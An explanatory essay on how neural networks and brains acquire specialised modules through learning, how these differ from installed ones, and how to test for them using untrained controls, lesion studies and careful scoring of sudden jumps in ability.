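# Modules that learning systems acquire without being built with them, and how they differ from installed ones

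## What it means to acquire a module nobody built in

In the study of minds and machines, a module is a part of a system that does one kind of job and can fail without much effect on the system's other jobs. Engineers build some modules. Others form while a system learns, without anyone specifying them or deciding where they should go. A neural network starts out with no separate part for language, planning or recognising faces, and after training it may handle all three. It may do so without having a separate part for any of them, and a part that did form might not behave like one that people installed.

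Face recognition is one example. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, trained a network on the faces of more than 1,700 people and on hundreds of kinds of object. The network learned from all the images as a single task, with nothing to indicate which were faces. After training, its later stages contained units dedicated to faces, while its early stages processed faces and objects alike. The human brain is similar in having a small area in the temporal lobe that responds specifically to faces. "We didn't build anything face-ish into our network," says Nancy Kanwisher, whose laboratory ran the study, in Michalowski's *An optimized solution for face recognition* (2022).

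### How a network learns

An artificial neural network is a long calculation made of simple steps. Its smallest part is a unit, or artificial neuron, which multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and puts the sum through a fixed function: a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is the constant and a is the unit's activation. Units sit in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. People choose this layout, which is called the architecture. A large model has billions of weights, which usually start as random numbers.

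Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, which measures how far the network's output is from the wanted one. For every weight, gradient descent calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it: w ← w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. This repeats over many examples. The rule contains no term for parts of the network or the jobs they do, so any division of labour has to come from somewhere else.

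Most language models use an architecture called the transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each as a list of numbers. Every layer has an attention step, which carries information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward step, which works on each position separately. Both steps add their results to each token's list, so later layers can use the results of earlier ones. The final layer turns the list into probabilities for the next token.

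### Origin and organisation

People often confuse the question of where a structure came from with the question of how the system is organised. The first is whether the structure existed before learning started or learning produced it. The second is whether different jobs depend on different parts or each job draws on units all over the system. In *The mind is a system of modules shaped by natural selection*, the philosopher Carruthers first asks whether the mind has a modular architecture, and only then whether evolution supplied it or each individual builds it through general learning.

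All four combinations occur, and mixture-of-experts models supply two of them. These are transformers that replace the feed-forward step with many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few experts for each token. Some designers assign experts to subjects in advance and train each on its own data, which builds in the division of labour even though the experts still have to learn their subjects. In ordinary models of this kind, the router learns which experts to pick. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) found that the experts in these ordinary models specialise in things like prepositions and punctuation. When they kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a school or university subject, scores fell by about 10 percentage points, because knowledge of the subject had spread across the experts.

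A built-in ability can come from a network's layout as a whole rather than from any one part. For example, *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* cites work in which a vision network with random weights could reconstruct corrupted images.

| | Modular | Spread out |
|---|---|---|
| **Built in** | Experts that designers assign to mathematics or biomedicine before training | The ability of an untrained vision network to restore damaged images |
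| **Learned** | Face units in a network that trained on faces and objects together | Subject knowledge in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model |

The ordinary mixture-of-experts model also shows why wiring is a poor guide to function. Structural modularity is the extent to which a network divides into groups of parts, with many connections within each group and few between groups. Functional modularity is the extent to which different tasks depend on different parts. A model can have clearly separate experts and still need nearly all of them to process a page of biology text.

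Learned systems can be modular too, so finding a module does not show whether it was learned or built in. Carruthers cites experiments in which people reason differently about a social contract and a physical risk, even when the two problems have the same logical structure, and he counts this as evidence for separate systems. Much of this research uses a card puzzle called the Wason selection task. A commenter under the online discussion *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* thinks that learning within one lifetime could create the same modular structure. The experiments cannot show which origin is right, because the participants have already had years of learning.

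### What counts as a module

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the classic account in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), which lists nine marks of modularity. The middle column below follows the explanations in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), and the right-hand column applies the marks to networks.

| Fodor's mark | Meaning | Could a trained network meet it? |
|---|---|---|
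| Domain specificity | It handles a narrow range of inputs or questions | Yes, and researchers can measure it |
| Mandatory operation | It runs whenever its input arrives, like it or not | Yes, but trivially: in most networks every unit computes on every input |
| Limited central accessibility | Its intermediate steps are closed to consciousness | Unclear, since few networks have anything like a central system |
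| Fast processing | It finishes in about half a second or less | Yes, but so does everything else in the network |
| Informational encapsulation | It cannot draw on information stored elsewhere in the system | In part at best for a transformer, where later layers read the output of earlier ones |
| Shallow outputs | Its results are cheap and general ("dog", not "proton") | Yes |
| Fixed neural architecture | It has its own circumscribed circuitry | Yes, if a limited set of units serves that job alone |
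| Characteristic breakdown | Damage removes this ability and spares others | Yes, and researchers can test it by switching units off |
| Characteristic pace and sequence of development | It matures on an inner timetable, which experience sets off | Not if training produced it |

Fodor required most of these marks to an appreciable degree and treated encapsulation as close to essential. His standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two equal lines with different arrowheads look unequal to someone who has just measured them, because the visual system does not use what the viewer knows.

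The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the developmental mark as a requirement that modules be innate, so a definition that includes it rules out learned modules from the start. Later writers have mostly dropped it. Carruthers starts from an "isolable functional sub-component", like a hi-fi tape deck that can be bought without the CD player, and he allows modules to share parts. Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in cognition*, complain that critics of modular theories have failed to engage with functional specialisation, the main reason for proposing modules.

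A workable definition of a module in a network keeps two criteria: it does one kind of job, and damaging it mainly impairs that job. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested six language models for this kind of selective breakdown. For each task, they took the 0.1% of feed-forward units that mattered most and replaced their activations with those from an altered version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks of the same broad kind (language, formal, physical or social reasoning) and by 2.5% on tasks of other kinds. This clearly meets the second criterion, but it leaves open whether the units are encapsulated, so it doesn't establish that they are modules in Fodor's sense.

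### Inborn or developed

The debate over the origins of modules began with the human mind, before neural networks existed. Nativists hold that much of the mind's structure precedes experience. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, Fodor argued that all lexical concepts, roughly the meanings of single words, are innate. On his view, modules are triggered by experience rather than learned from it. Nativists cite language as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that children in every culture normally reach its milestones at similar ages, using single words at about a year old, clipped phrases six months later, and complex grammar at about two.

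The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith proposed in 1992 that modules can instead be produced by development. A child begins with general learning abilities and some biases towards attending to particular things, and long practice turns these into organised skills that run automatically. Carruthers, who rejects the idea, says it would make the ability to reason about other people's minds a module in the same way that a grandmaster's skill at chess is. *Intelligence as a Developing Function* defends neuroconstructivism, a related view that brain and cognition develop together and that new representations grow only out of earlier, simpler ones.

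Carruthers argues for evolved modules from biology, computation and child development. Distinct functions in the body tend to have distinct organs, such as the heart and the liver. A mental process that had to consult everything a person believes would face an unmanageable number of combinations. He also thinks a general learner could not explain why children develop along similar lines across cultures, despite wide differences in experience and general intelligence. For Carruthers, most evolved modules are themselves learning systems, like the one a desert ant uses to work out the distance and direction of food from its nest.

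The computational argument is weaker than it looks. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a system can have access to a whole database without reading all of it, so it can stay workable even if its access to information is unrestricted. Trained networks also weaken the argument from regular development somewhat. Han and colleagues found much the same pattern of which tasks share units in six models from four different families, although nobody had given any of the models a plan for those tasks. The comparison with children is imperfect because the models are all transformers and learn from broadly similar text, whereas Carruthers stresses how much children's experience varies. Still, regular outcomes do not by themselves require an inborn plan. The face network similarly shows that a learner can acquire face units without starting with anything specific to faces, but it doesn't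 show whether babies do.

### "Emergent" and "installed"

In its simplest sense, "emergent" means that no designer specified the part. The face units that Dobs and colleagues reported are emergent in this sense, even though recognising faces was one of the network's tasks.

A stricter definition also requires that nobody trained the system for the ability. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) trained a network without category labels to give similar codes to altered copies of the same picture, while keeping the dimensions of the code as independent as possible. Units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and written words still appeared, and switching off each group harmed the recognition of different things.

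*Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks* (2024) is a more mixed case. Its networks learned from objects first, and then only their final layer was trained on faces. The study found its specialised face units in that same layer, so those units had some direct training.

Writers on language models also call an ability emergent when small models lack it and larger ones suddenly have it. This use of the word describes how scores change with model size, and a score can jump without the ability having a dedicated part of the model. Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, apply the idea to modules themselves. They report signs that a grouping of physical-reasoning tasks is absent in models with 410 million and 1.4 billion weights and first appears at 2.8 billion, and they have registered a prediction to test this. It is safer to use "emergent" only for what nobody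 designed, and to describe a sudden change with size as a jump.

Designers install a capability when they put it in on purpose. They can give it a place in the architecture, such as by reserving experts for particular subjects. They can work out weights that carry out a known procedure and set them without training. Or they can train for the capability, using examples or rewards that exercise it. This kind of training guarantees the least about how the capability is organised. A network trained on arithmetic should get better at arithmetic, but the skill may end up in a compact set of units or spread across the whole network.

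The difference between installed and emergent modules is a matter of degree, because designers always choose something, whether the goal, the data or the part itself. EMO, a mixture-of-experts model built by Wang and colleagues, is a borderline case. The one constraint added in training requires all the tokens in a document to choose their experts from a shared pool, on the assumption that a document usually sticks to one subject. The router chooses the pool without subject labels, by averaging its preferences over the document and taking the d highest-ranking experts.

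The number d sets how many experts the tokens in a document can draw on. EMO's router chooses 8 of 127 experts for each token, so the model is an ordinary one when d is 127, while every token in a document has to use the same experts when d is 8. Wang and colleagues drew d at random for each document so that the finished model would work with pools of many sizes. Its experts came to group by subject, such as mathematics or code, and it lost about 1 percentage point when only a quarter of them were kept, compared with 10 for the ordinary model.

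Wang and colleagues use "emergent modularity" in their title, and they also conclude that "modularity can be built into large language models". Both descriptions of this result are fair. They decided that there should be groups and supplied the hint that produced them, but they did not decide which subjects would get a group or which experts would belong to it. Designers who assign experts by hand make those decisions too, but Wang and colleagues argue that doing so reduces flexibility and overall performance.

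### The order of checks

Anyone judging whether training gave a system a module can take the evidence in this order:

1. Examine the system before training, by running the same analysis on random weights (an untrained control). In one small language model, Li and Li found that two closely related grammar tasks already shared about 15% of their most important units at this stage, against a baseline of about 4%.
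2. Weigh the behaviour. A new ability is a reason to look inside, but it may turn out to be spread out, and an apparent jump may come from the way of scoring.
3. Find a candidate: a set of units, or a pattern across many units, that goes with one kind of job.
4. Remove the candidate and see what fails. The case is stronger if damage to another part does the reverse, a pattern called double dissociation.
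5. Ask why it formed, and whether the goal, the data or the architecture pushed the system towards it.
6. Compare it with an installed module for the same job, including how cleanly each comes out and what else breaks when it does.

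## Checking what was there before learning began

If a system acquired a module through training, the module wasn't there beforehand, so the first step is to check the starting point. An investigator lists everything that people supplied, then runs the same tests on an untrained copy of the system. There are five places to look.

| Where to look | What it can supply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Assumptions about how the input is organised, or a whole procedure | Convolution, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image |
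| Starting weights | Whatever earlier training left behind | A general language model that people go on to fine-tune for medicine |
| Training goal | A demand for one particular ability | A reward for naming the person in a photograph |
| Data | Demonstrations of the ability, or labels that mark out a category | Photographs that people have sorted into faces and objects |
| Attached tools | Work that the network then doesn't have to do | A calculator, or a program that checks proofs |

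Every learner has something built in before it starts learning. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, argues this in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) using the No Free Lunch theorem: every learner generalises in some particular way, its starting algorithm affects which way, and no algorithm is best for every problem. The check should therefore look for anything built in that is specific to the suspected module's job. Convolution, for example, makes both faces and cars easier to learn, while a face template in the starting weights would help only with faces.

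The answer also depends on when the investigator takes learning to have begun. Suppose a language model can plan after fine-tuning. To find out whether fine-tuning produced the ability, the investigator should test the pretrained model, which may have been able to plan already. Testing a model with random weights would instead help show whether training as a whole produced it. A similar dispute comes up in biology, where some people argue that evolution is just learning over a longer timescale. Marcus objects that this stretches "learning" to cover any change at all, even the formation of rocks.

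### AlphaZero as a worked example

In 2017 the AI laboratory DeepMind described two systems that learned by playing against themselves: AlphaGo Zero, for the board game Go, and AlphaZero, for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Its researchers wrote that AlphaGo Zero had reached superhuman strength "starting *tabula rasa*", as a blank slate that knew only the rules. Marcus examined the published design to see what else AlphaGo Zero had started with.

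Marcus treats cognition as a function f(a, r, k, e), where a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate formats for representing things, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. In a true blank slate, r and k are zero and a is close to zero, perhaps only a rule for adjusting weights after a reward. He found that DeepMind had set none of the three to zero.

The largest built-in component was Monte Carlo tree search, which follows possible moves and replies as a branching tree and keeps statistics on which branches turn out well. DeepMind's programmers wrote this procedure, so the system never had to learn it. They also supplied the rules and the board's structure, and arranged convolutional layers to suit the board so the network could recognise the same pattern of stones in different places. For AlphaGo Zero, they added a sampling routine that uses the rotations and reflections of a Go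 board. They left it out of AlphaZero's chess experiments because chess has no such rotational symmetry, and Marcus presumes that this choice also drew on human knowledge.

He then compared the result with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games.

| Supplied before learning | AlphaGo Zero | Atari system |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the game | Yes | No |
| Format made for the game | Yes, the board | No, only the screen's pixels, the score and the joystick moves |
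| Use of the game's symmetries | Yes | No |
| Tree search | Yes | No |
| Convolution | Yes | Yes |

Marcus concludes that AlphaGo Zero owes part of its strength to its extra structure, which assumes that the Atari system could not have mastered Go. He had no test of this, only a suspicion that DeepMind had tried that system on Go and not reported the failure. His list of built-in parts is better supported than his conclusion, because anyone can check the list against the published design, whereas showing that a part is necessary takes an experiment without it. Marcus concedes that, as far as he knew, nobody had searched systematically for the kinds of built-in knowledge that help across many different problems.

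The inventory still helps someone looking for emergent modules. AlphaGo Zero's search procedure can't be one, because people wrote it. Its judgement of which positions are promising remains a candidate, since nobody supplied it. DeepMind reported that the system had rediscovered much of what human players know about Go. MuZero, a later DeepMind system, also had to learn how its games worked, but it kept the built-in search.

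Marcus thinks broader intelligence will need more built-in machinery, and he listed ten candidates. Most concern the physical world: objects, the uses an object offers, continuity in space and time, causality, recognizing a thing wherever it appears, and the ability to represent sets, places, paths, obstacles and lasting individuals. Three are closer to logic, namely structured representations like those of algebra, operations on variables, and the distinction between a type (dog) and a token (this dog). The tenth is the ability to weigh costs against benefits. He later regretted leaving out time.

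He presented the list on 5 October 2017 in a debate with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who worked at New York University and Facebook. LeCun answered that none of the ten had to be innate. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?*, the organisers, the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, summarised LeCun's position as the view that general mechanisms for learning from the environment will matter most. They compared the dispute to the older one between nativists and empiricists about the human mind.

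Marcus cites LeCun's own work in support of building knowledge in. Convolution, for which LeCun is best known, builds one of the ten items into a network, and in 1989 LeCun wrote that generalisation improves as the amount of built-in knowledge increases. This doesn't quite refute LeCun's position, because a part can make learning faster without being necessary, and with enough data a network might learn what convolution builds in. Marcus has a better argument for building things in even when a system could learn them: learning can take a lot of resources or be dangerous. A young ibex on a cliff could fall if it had to learn to walk by trial and error.

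### What tools and test setups supply

General models have since solved many problems that seemed to call for the machinery on Marcus's list. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published results on 372 of about 4,000 open mathematics problems that it had given to an unreleased model. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) put full solutions at 63% and solutions to special cases at another 27%. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, so most of the work went beyond finding one case that breaks a conjecture.

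These results count against the idea that a system must start with rich symbolic machinery to reason abstractly, but how strongly depends on how the model used outside software. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results have a complete certificate from Lean, a human-written symbolic program that checks every step of a formal proof. If the model consulted Lean while working and tried again whenever a step failed, some of the system's reliability came from outside the network. If Lean only checked finished proofs, it confirmed the results but didn't help produce them.

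OpenAI has not said which of these happened, as Marcus (2026) complains in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*. He also notes that the company disclosed nothing about the model's architecture or training data. He thinks the system could be a real step towards general intelligence, or "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data" that would not work outside fields where software can verify the answers.

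Prompts belong in the inventory too, since a prompt can contain an idea. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the October proofs. The issue had already come up in September, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI's researchers prompted their model after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that OpenAI denies having seen that work.

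The Navier–Stokes solution also took about 10,000 AI agents, Live Science reported. When that many copies of a model work together, something has to divide up the task and combine the results, and an investigator should ask whether people designed that arrangement. Leech and colleagues estimate that the October results took only about three hours of ordinary computing each, which rules out the use of that many agents.

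The test setup can also help a system. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that tests reasoning in unfamiliar situations. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. These are ARC Prize figures, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The model was the same both times, so the gap of almost 30 points came from the setup. Even the lower score depends on more than the network, because the standard setup has to present the puzzles and pass on the model's moves.

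The previous version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, gives a rough idea of how far hand-built knowledge goes without a neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, which searches for short programs that fit a puzzle's examples, guided by pattern-matchers that encode "core knowledge". AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public questions at $0.000035 per task, and 31.53% on a contest leaderboard when Case and Danger combined it with a neural system from 2025. Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to Mowshowitz's post. Hand-built knowledge is very cheap here, and it helped the older neural system, but so far it has performed far worse than large-scale learning.

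Marcus now mainly advocates neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic software. In a 2025 essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he argued that the leading companies were quietly moving toward it. In 2026, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he wrote that language models have persistent weaknesses in planning, reasoning and generalisation. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (November 2026), he complains mostly about money and reliability. He argues that training costs too much, profits remain elusive, and any improvement may come too slowly to justify the investment.

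The mathematical results are hard to reconcile with a general weakness in reasoning, though combining the learner with a symbolic system might explain some of them. If the results depended heavily on Lean, Marcus could fairly say that symbolic machinery mattered. But that machinery would have been attached to the learner from outside, so it would not refute LeCun's claim that objects, causes and variables need not be innate.

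### Running the same test on an untrained network

An inventory covers only what people know they have supplied. Structure can also be present by accident, and the untrained control is meant to detect it.

*Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021) showed that face detection can arise in a network with random weights. Baek and colleagues took AlexNet, an image-recognition network with five convolutional layers, removed the three layers that sort images into classes, and left the rest untrained. They then showed it greyscale pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, controlled for brightness, contrast, size and position.

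Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units in the fifth layer responded significantly more to faces than to the other pictures. The threshold for significance was one in a thousand, with no correction for the number of tests, so about 43 units would pass by chance. Face-selective units were almost absent from the first two layers and made up about half a percent of each later one. On a standard index, their selectivity was comparable to that of face neurons in monkeys.

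The researchers tested other explanations for the effect. The units responded more strongly to whole faces than to scrambled ones or images that kept only a face's texture, which suggests that they weren't just responding to a part such as an eye. They also responded more strongly to faces in four new sets of photographs, so the result wasn't peculiar to one set. The effect held when the researchers varied the spread of the random weights from 5% to 200% of the usual value.

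A simple classifier that used only the untrained network's face-selective units could tell faces from other objects nearly as well as one that used the whole layer. However, the researchers had to train the classifier, so the network as a whole could not detect faces before any learning. Classifiers that used units selective for other objects also did about as well. The face-selective units were therefore sufficient for the task, but nothing suggests that the task depended on them, as it would on a module.

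Random networks also contain units selective for objects other than faces. When Baek and colleagues showed such networks the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, they found selective units for 39 classes, including a flower called the gazania. Classes with simple, distinctive shapes tended to have more of these units. Layers of random filters already respond differently to different shapes, so among tens of thousands of units, some will happen to respond most to a round shape with dark spots placed like facial features.

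Baek and colleagues then trained the network on three sets of images. Average selectivity for faces rose with a version of ImageNet that had added face images. It fell with ordinary ImageNet, which contains faces but has no class for them, and with a version that had almost no faces. Even the network trained on the added faces ended up with fewer face-selective units than it started with, although it detected faces better. The researchers think training sharpened the strong units and pruned the weak ones.

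Face-selective units in a trained network may have been there before training, so selectivity alone can't show that a system has learned anything. Counting the units before and after training can also mislead, because a drop in their number might look like a loss of ability. The comparison has to include how selective the units are and how well the network performs, using the same pictures and threshold for both networks.

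Sometimes the control gives the opposite result. In *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2024) tested whether VGG-16, a network trained to recognise objects, also distinguished pleasant, neutral and unpleasant pictures. By their measure, every filter prefers one of the three categories, however slightly, so having a preference was not in itself evidence of selectivity. They therefore discarded the fifth of filters with the weakest preferences and kept only those that preferred the same category in two separate picture collections.

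In the trained network, selectivity grew stronger in later layers. In a copy with random weights, it was low throughout and showed no such increase. From the fifth layer onwards, the trained network also had more filters that passed the test. Liu and colleagues then added a small output layer, trained it to recognise each category, and switched off the selective filters. In the worst case, the score for recognising unpleasant pictures fell from 0.62 to 0.13, while switching off the same number of random filters changed almost nothing. Together, these results are good evidence that the network acquired its selective filters through learning.

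### The brain's reading area

Researchers cannot reset a brain to random weights, but people who have not learned to read are a fair substitute when the suspected module is for reading. Writing is only a few thousand years old, and for most of that time few people could read, so a module for reading could not have evolved. Yet literate adults have one, a small region on the underside of the brain's left half, towards the back, that responds more to written words than to other images. Neuroscientists call it the visual word form area, and it sits in much the same place whatever the language or script.

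Damage there can abolish reading but spare other abilities. *The impact of learning to read on visual processing* (Fernandes and Kolinsky, 2015) describes the first such case, which the neurologist Jules Déjerine published in 1892. After a lesion in this part of the brain, his patient Monsieur C. could no longer read, though he could still write and had no other cognitive disorder. One case can't establish the function's exact location, but a module should break down selectively in this way.

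Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, observed the region as it formed by scanning ten French children six times between the end of kindergarten and the end of the first school year, and eight of them again a year later. The children were about six at the start and could read at most seven words a minute. In the scanner they saw words, numbers, tools, houses, faces and bodies while looking for the cartoon character Waldo, a task that held their attention without requiring them to read.

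Before the children started school, their scans showed clear responses to faces, houses, tools and bodies, but none specific to words. A word response in the reading area became significant about four months after school started, and it was already at the adult location. By the end of the year, the children read 33 words a minute on average. Eight of the ten eventually had a clear cluster of activity for words in or near the area, and the other two had weaker activity there.

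The children were also getting older, and a study that follows one group can't fully separate the effects of age and schooling, but comparisons between readers and non-readers can. Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues cite research in which six-year-olds who had taught themselves to read already had the specialised area, while children of the same age who couldn't read did not. Adults who never learned to read don't develop it either.

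The researchers also used the repeated scans to look back at the voxels (small cubes of tissue that a scanner measures) that preferred words by the end, 172 in the average child. Before school, these voxels had responded most to tools, then to bodies, and only weakly to faces and houses. They kept their response to tools as their response to words grew.

Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues conclude that reading develops in cortex that is still relatively unspecialised, but their evidence is mixed. Voxels that strongly preferred another category responded less to words, both before and after the children learned to read. However, before the children learned to read, the future reading voxels did not differ significantly in specialisation from the rest of the surrounding region, so a scan before school could not have identified the future reading area from its responses to pictures.

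Something must still guide reading to the same place in nearly everyone. The best candidate is this region's connections to the brain areas that handle spoken language. Its visual biases may matter too. It favours fine detail at the centre of gaze, and it may favour line junctions like those in T and L. It also matures slowly, which would keep it open to change when school begins. These suggestions come from other studies, and the scans of the ten children did not test them. If they are right, the brain's "architecture" and "starting weights" make this site suitable for reading before school provides the data and the goal.

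Martin, Durisko and colleagues (2019), in *The VWFA Is the Home of Orthographic Learning*, taught twelve English-speaking adults to read a script in which 35 pictures of houses stood for the sounds of English. Pictures of houses normally activate a brain area that responds to places, rather than the reading area. After two weeks of training, the response to words in this script had grown in the reading area but not in the place area, and larger increases were associated with faster reading. So where the response grew depended more on how the symbols were used than on what they looked like. However, these adults already had a reading area, so the experiment can't show what originally determined its location.

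Researchers disagree about whether learning to read displaces other brain functions. According to the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's theory of neuronal recycling, a cultural skill takes over brain tissue that would otherwise serve an older function, such as recognising faces. Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues (2024) review evidence on both sides in *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*. In illiterate adults, the patch that would have become the reading area responds to faces, and one study of schoolchildren found that areas that respond to limbs lost territory to words over several years. But literate people are better than illiterate people at recognising faces and objects, which would be surprising if reading had taken over tissue used for those tasks.

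Yeatman and colleagues tested the idea directly in a randomised trial. They assigned 48 five-year-olds to a two-week camp with 30 hours of teaching in either letters or spoken language, and measured the magnetic fields of their brains before and after. The response to words relative to cars changed differently in the two groups, mainly because the response to words fell unexpectedly among the children taught spoken language. Nobody has a good explanation for that fall. Among the children taught letters, those whose response to words increased more also tended to show larger increases in their response to faces (r = 0.48), whereas direct competition should produce the opposite.

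The trial is weak evidence about the long run because two weeks of letters were not enough to produce a response specific to words, and the method blurs neighbouring areas together. To reconcile the findings, Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues suggest that reading takes over tissue not yet specialised for any category, so it displaces nothing at the time but limits the later growth of face areas. These areas expand through childhood, and on this account they grow more on the right in readers because they have less room on the left. This would explain why illiterate adults respond to faces at the site, and it fits the ten children, whose right-hemisphere responses to faces rose with their reading speed.

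Reading may also alter a function without taking over the brain area that supports it. The visual system initially treats mirror images such as b and d as the same, which is useful for recognizing objects but makes letters harder to tell apart. Fernandes and Kolinsky describe this as one of the visual habits that literacy changes, and suggest that reading may affect only the habits that interfere with it.

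### A universal learner or evolved modules?

The brain can acquire modules that evolution never designed, such as the one for reading. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, thinks that nearly all of the mind develops this way. In his view, the brain is a "universal learning machine" that starts with learning and reward systems, a rough initial architecture and a small library of simple circuits, and learns everything else of importance. He contrasts this with evolved modularity, a nativist view that learning mostly adjusts existing machinery.

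Cannell's most striking evidence comes from ferrets. In 2000 Sharma and colleagues reported rerouting the nerve pathways from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. This auditory cortex developed the edge-detecting responses typical of visual cortex, and the animals could see with it, though less well than with the usual area. Some blind people learn to navigate by the echoes of clicks, and they process the echoes largely in cortex that would otherwise serve vision. Cannell also argues that because the genome has limited room for instructions, evolution should favour a compact learner over many specialised circuits.

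The ferret experiments are strong evidence that auditory cortex isn't limited to processing sound, but weaker evidence that it starts out blank. The surgeons changed its input and left its internal wiring alone, and that wiring may suit sights and sounds equally well, much as convolution suits both faces and cars. The ferrets' poorer vision is consistent with either view. Cannell attributes it to crude surgery, while a critic can say that visual cortex has some built-in advantage.

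Early skills are a harder problem for Cannell. Marcus points to animals that can walk, and to some degree avoid obstacles, within moments of birth, and to newborn chicks that appear to recognise faces. He also cites an experiment in which the basic structure of the newborn brain formed even without signals passing between neurons, the main route by which experience reaches the brain. Cannell's library of simple circuits could account for some of this. But the larger that library is, the less his view differs from the one he opposes, and he gives no firm limit on its size.

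Critics also argue that if the cortex is a general learner, another region should take over when one is damaged, yet such damage can cause a lasting and specific disability, such as an inability to recognise faces. Cannell replies that destroying tissue destroys whatever it had learned, and that people often recover after long retraining. Age seems to matter. Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues describe an adult whose reading area emerged much more slowly than the children's, over several months within a two-year study. A brain could start as a general learner and still become less able to reassign its parts.

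The objection Cannell's critics press hardest is the brain's regular layout. The same areas do the same jobs in almost everyone, and to a large extent across species, which suggests an inherited plan. Cannell answers that location could explain much of this, since the visual areas are where signals from the eyes arrive. The reading area supports him, because reading is far too recent to have an inherited module, yet it ends up in the same place in person after person. But the routes from the eyes and the links to language areas are also inherited, and they are in place before a child sees a letter. A regular layout is therefore good evidence that brains share starting conditions, but not that they contain a module built for the job.

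## Judging a sudden jump in ability

An untrained control shows what a system started with. The next evidence is usually behaviour. Sudden improvement gets the most attention, as when a model fails a task at one size, or at one point in its training, and does well at the next. A new part forming inside the model could cause such a jump in score, but so could other things.

### How a metric can create a jump

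In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) define an "emergent" ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. On a graph, the score stays near chance until models reach a certain size, then rises well above chance.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" describes eight tasks, tested across five families of language model, on which scores stayed near chance until the models reached a certain size and then jumped. GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers, until it had 13 billion weights, and LaMDA until it had 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion clearly did. Progress on a test of word meanings was especially hard to predict. GPT-3 failed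 it even at 175 billion weights, and its developers thought the architecture or the training goal might be to blame. PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion weights without the changes they had suggested.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of metric can produce these jumps. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer of L tokens counts only if every token is right. If the errors are independent, accuracy is about p^L. For an answer of ten tokens:

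| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability p. As p rises from 80% to 95%, the share of answers that are entirely right rises more than fivefold. At 50%, the model gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it will usually score zero on a test with a hundred questions. The average number of wrong tokens per answer is 10(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises, with no jump.

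Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether such jumps depend on how answers are scored, using four GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens someone would have to correct, the improvement was smooth. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model scored above chance.

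Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities identified there appeared under one of two metrics. One requires the output to match the target exactly, and the other gives a point only if the model puts the highest probability on the correct option. The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses those metrics, since common metrics will account for many of the jumps anyway. The team gave a more direct demonstration with networks that reconstruct images. Average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when the team counted only images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

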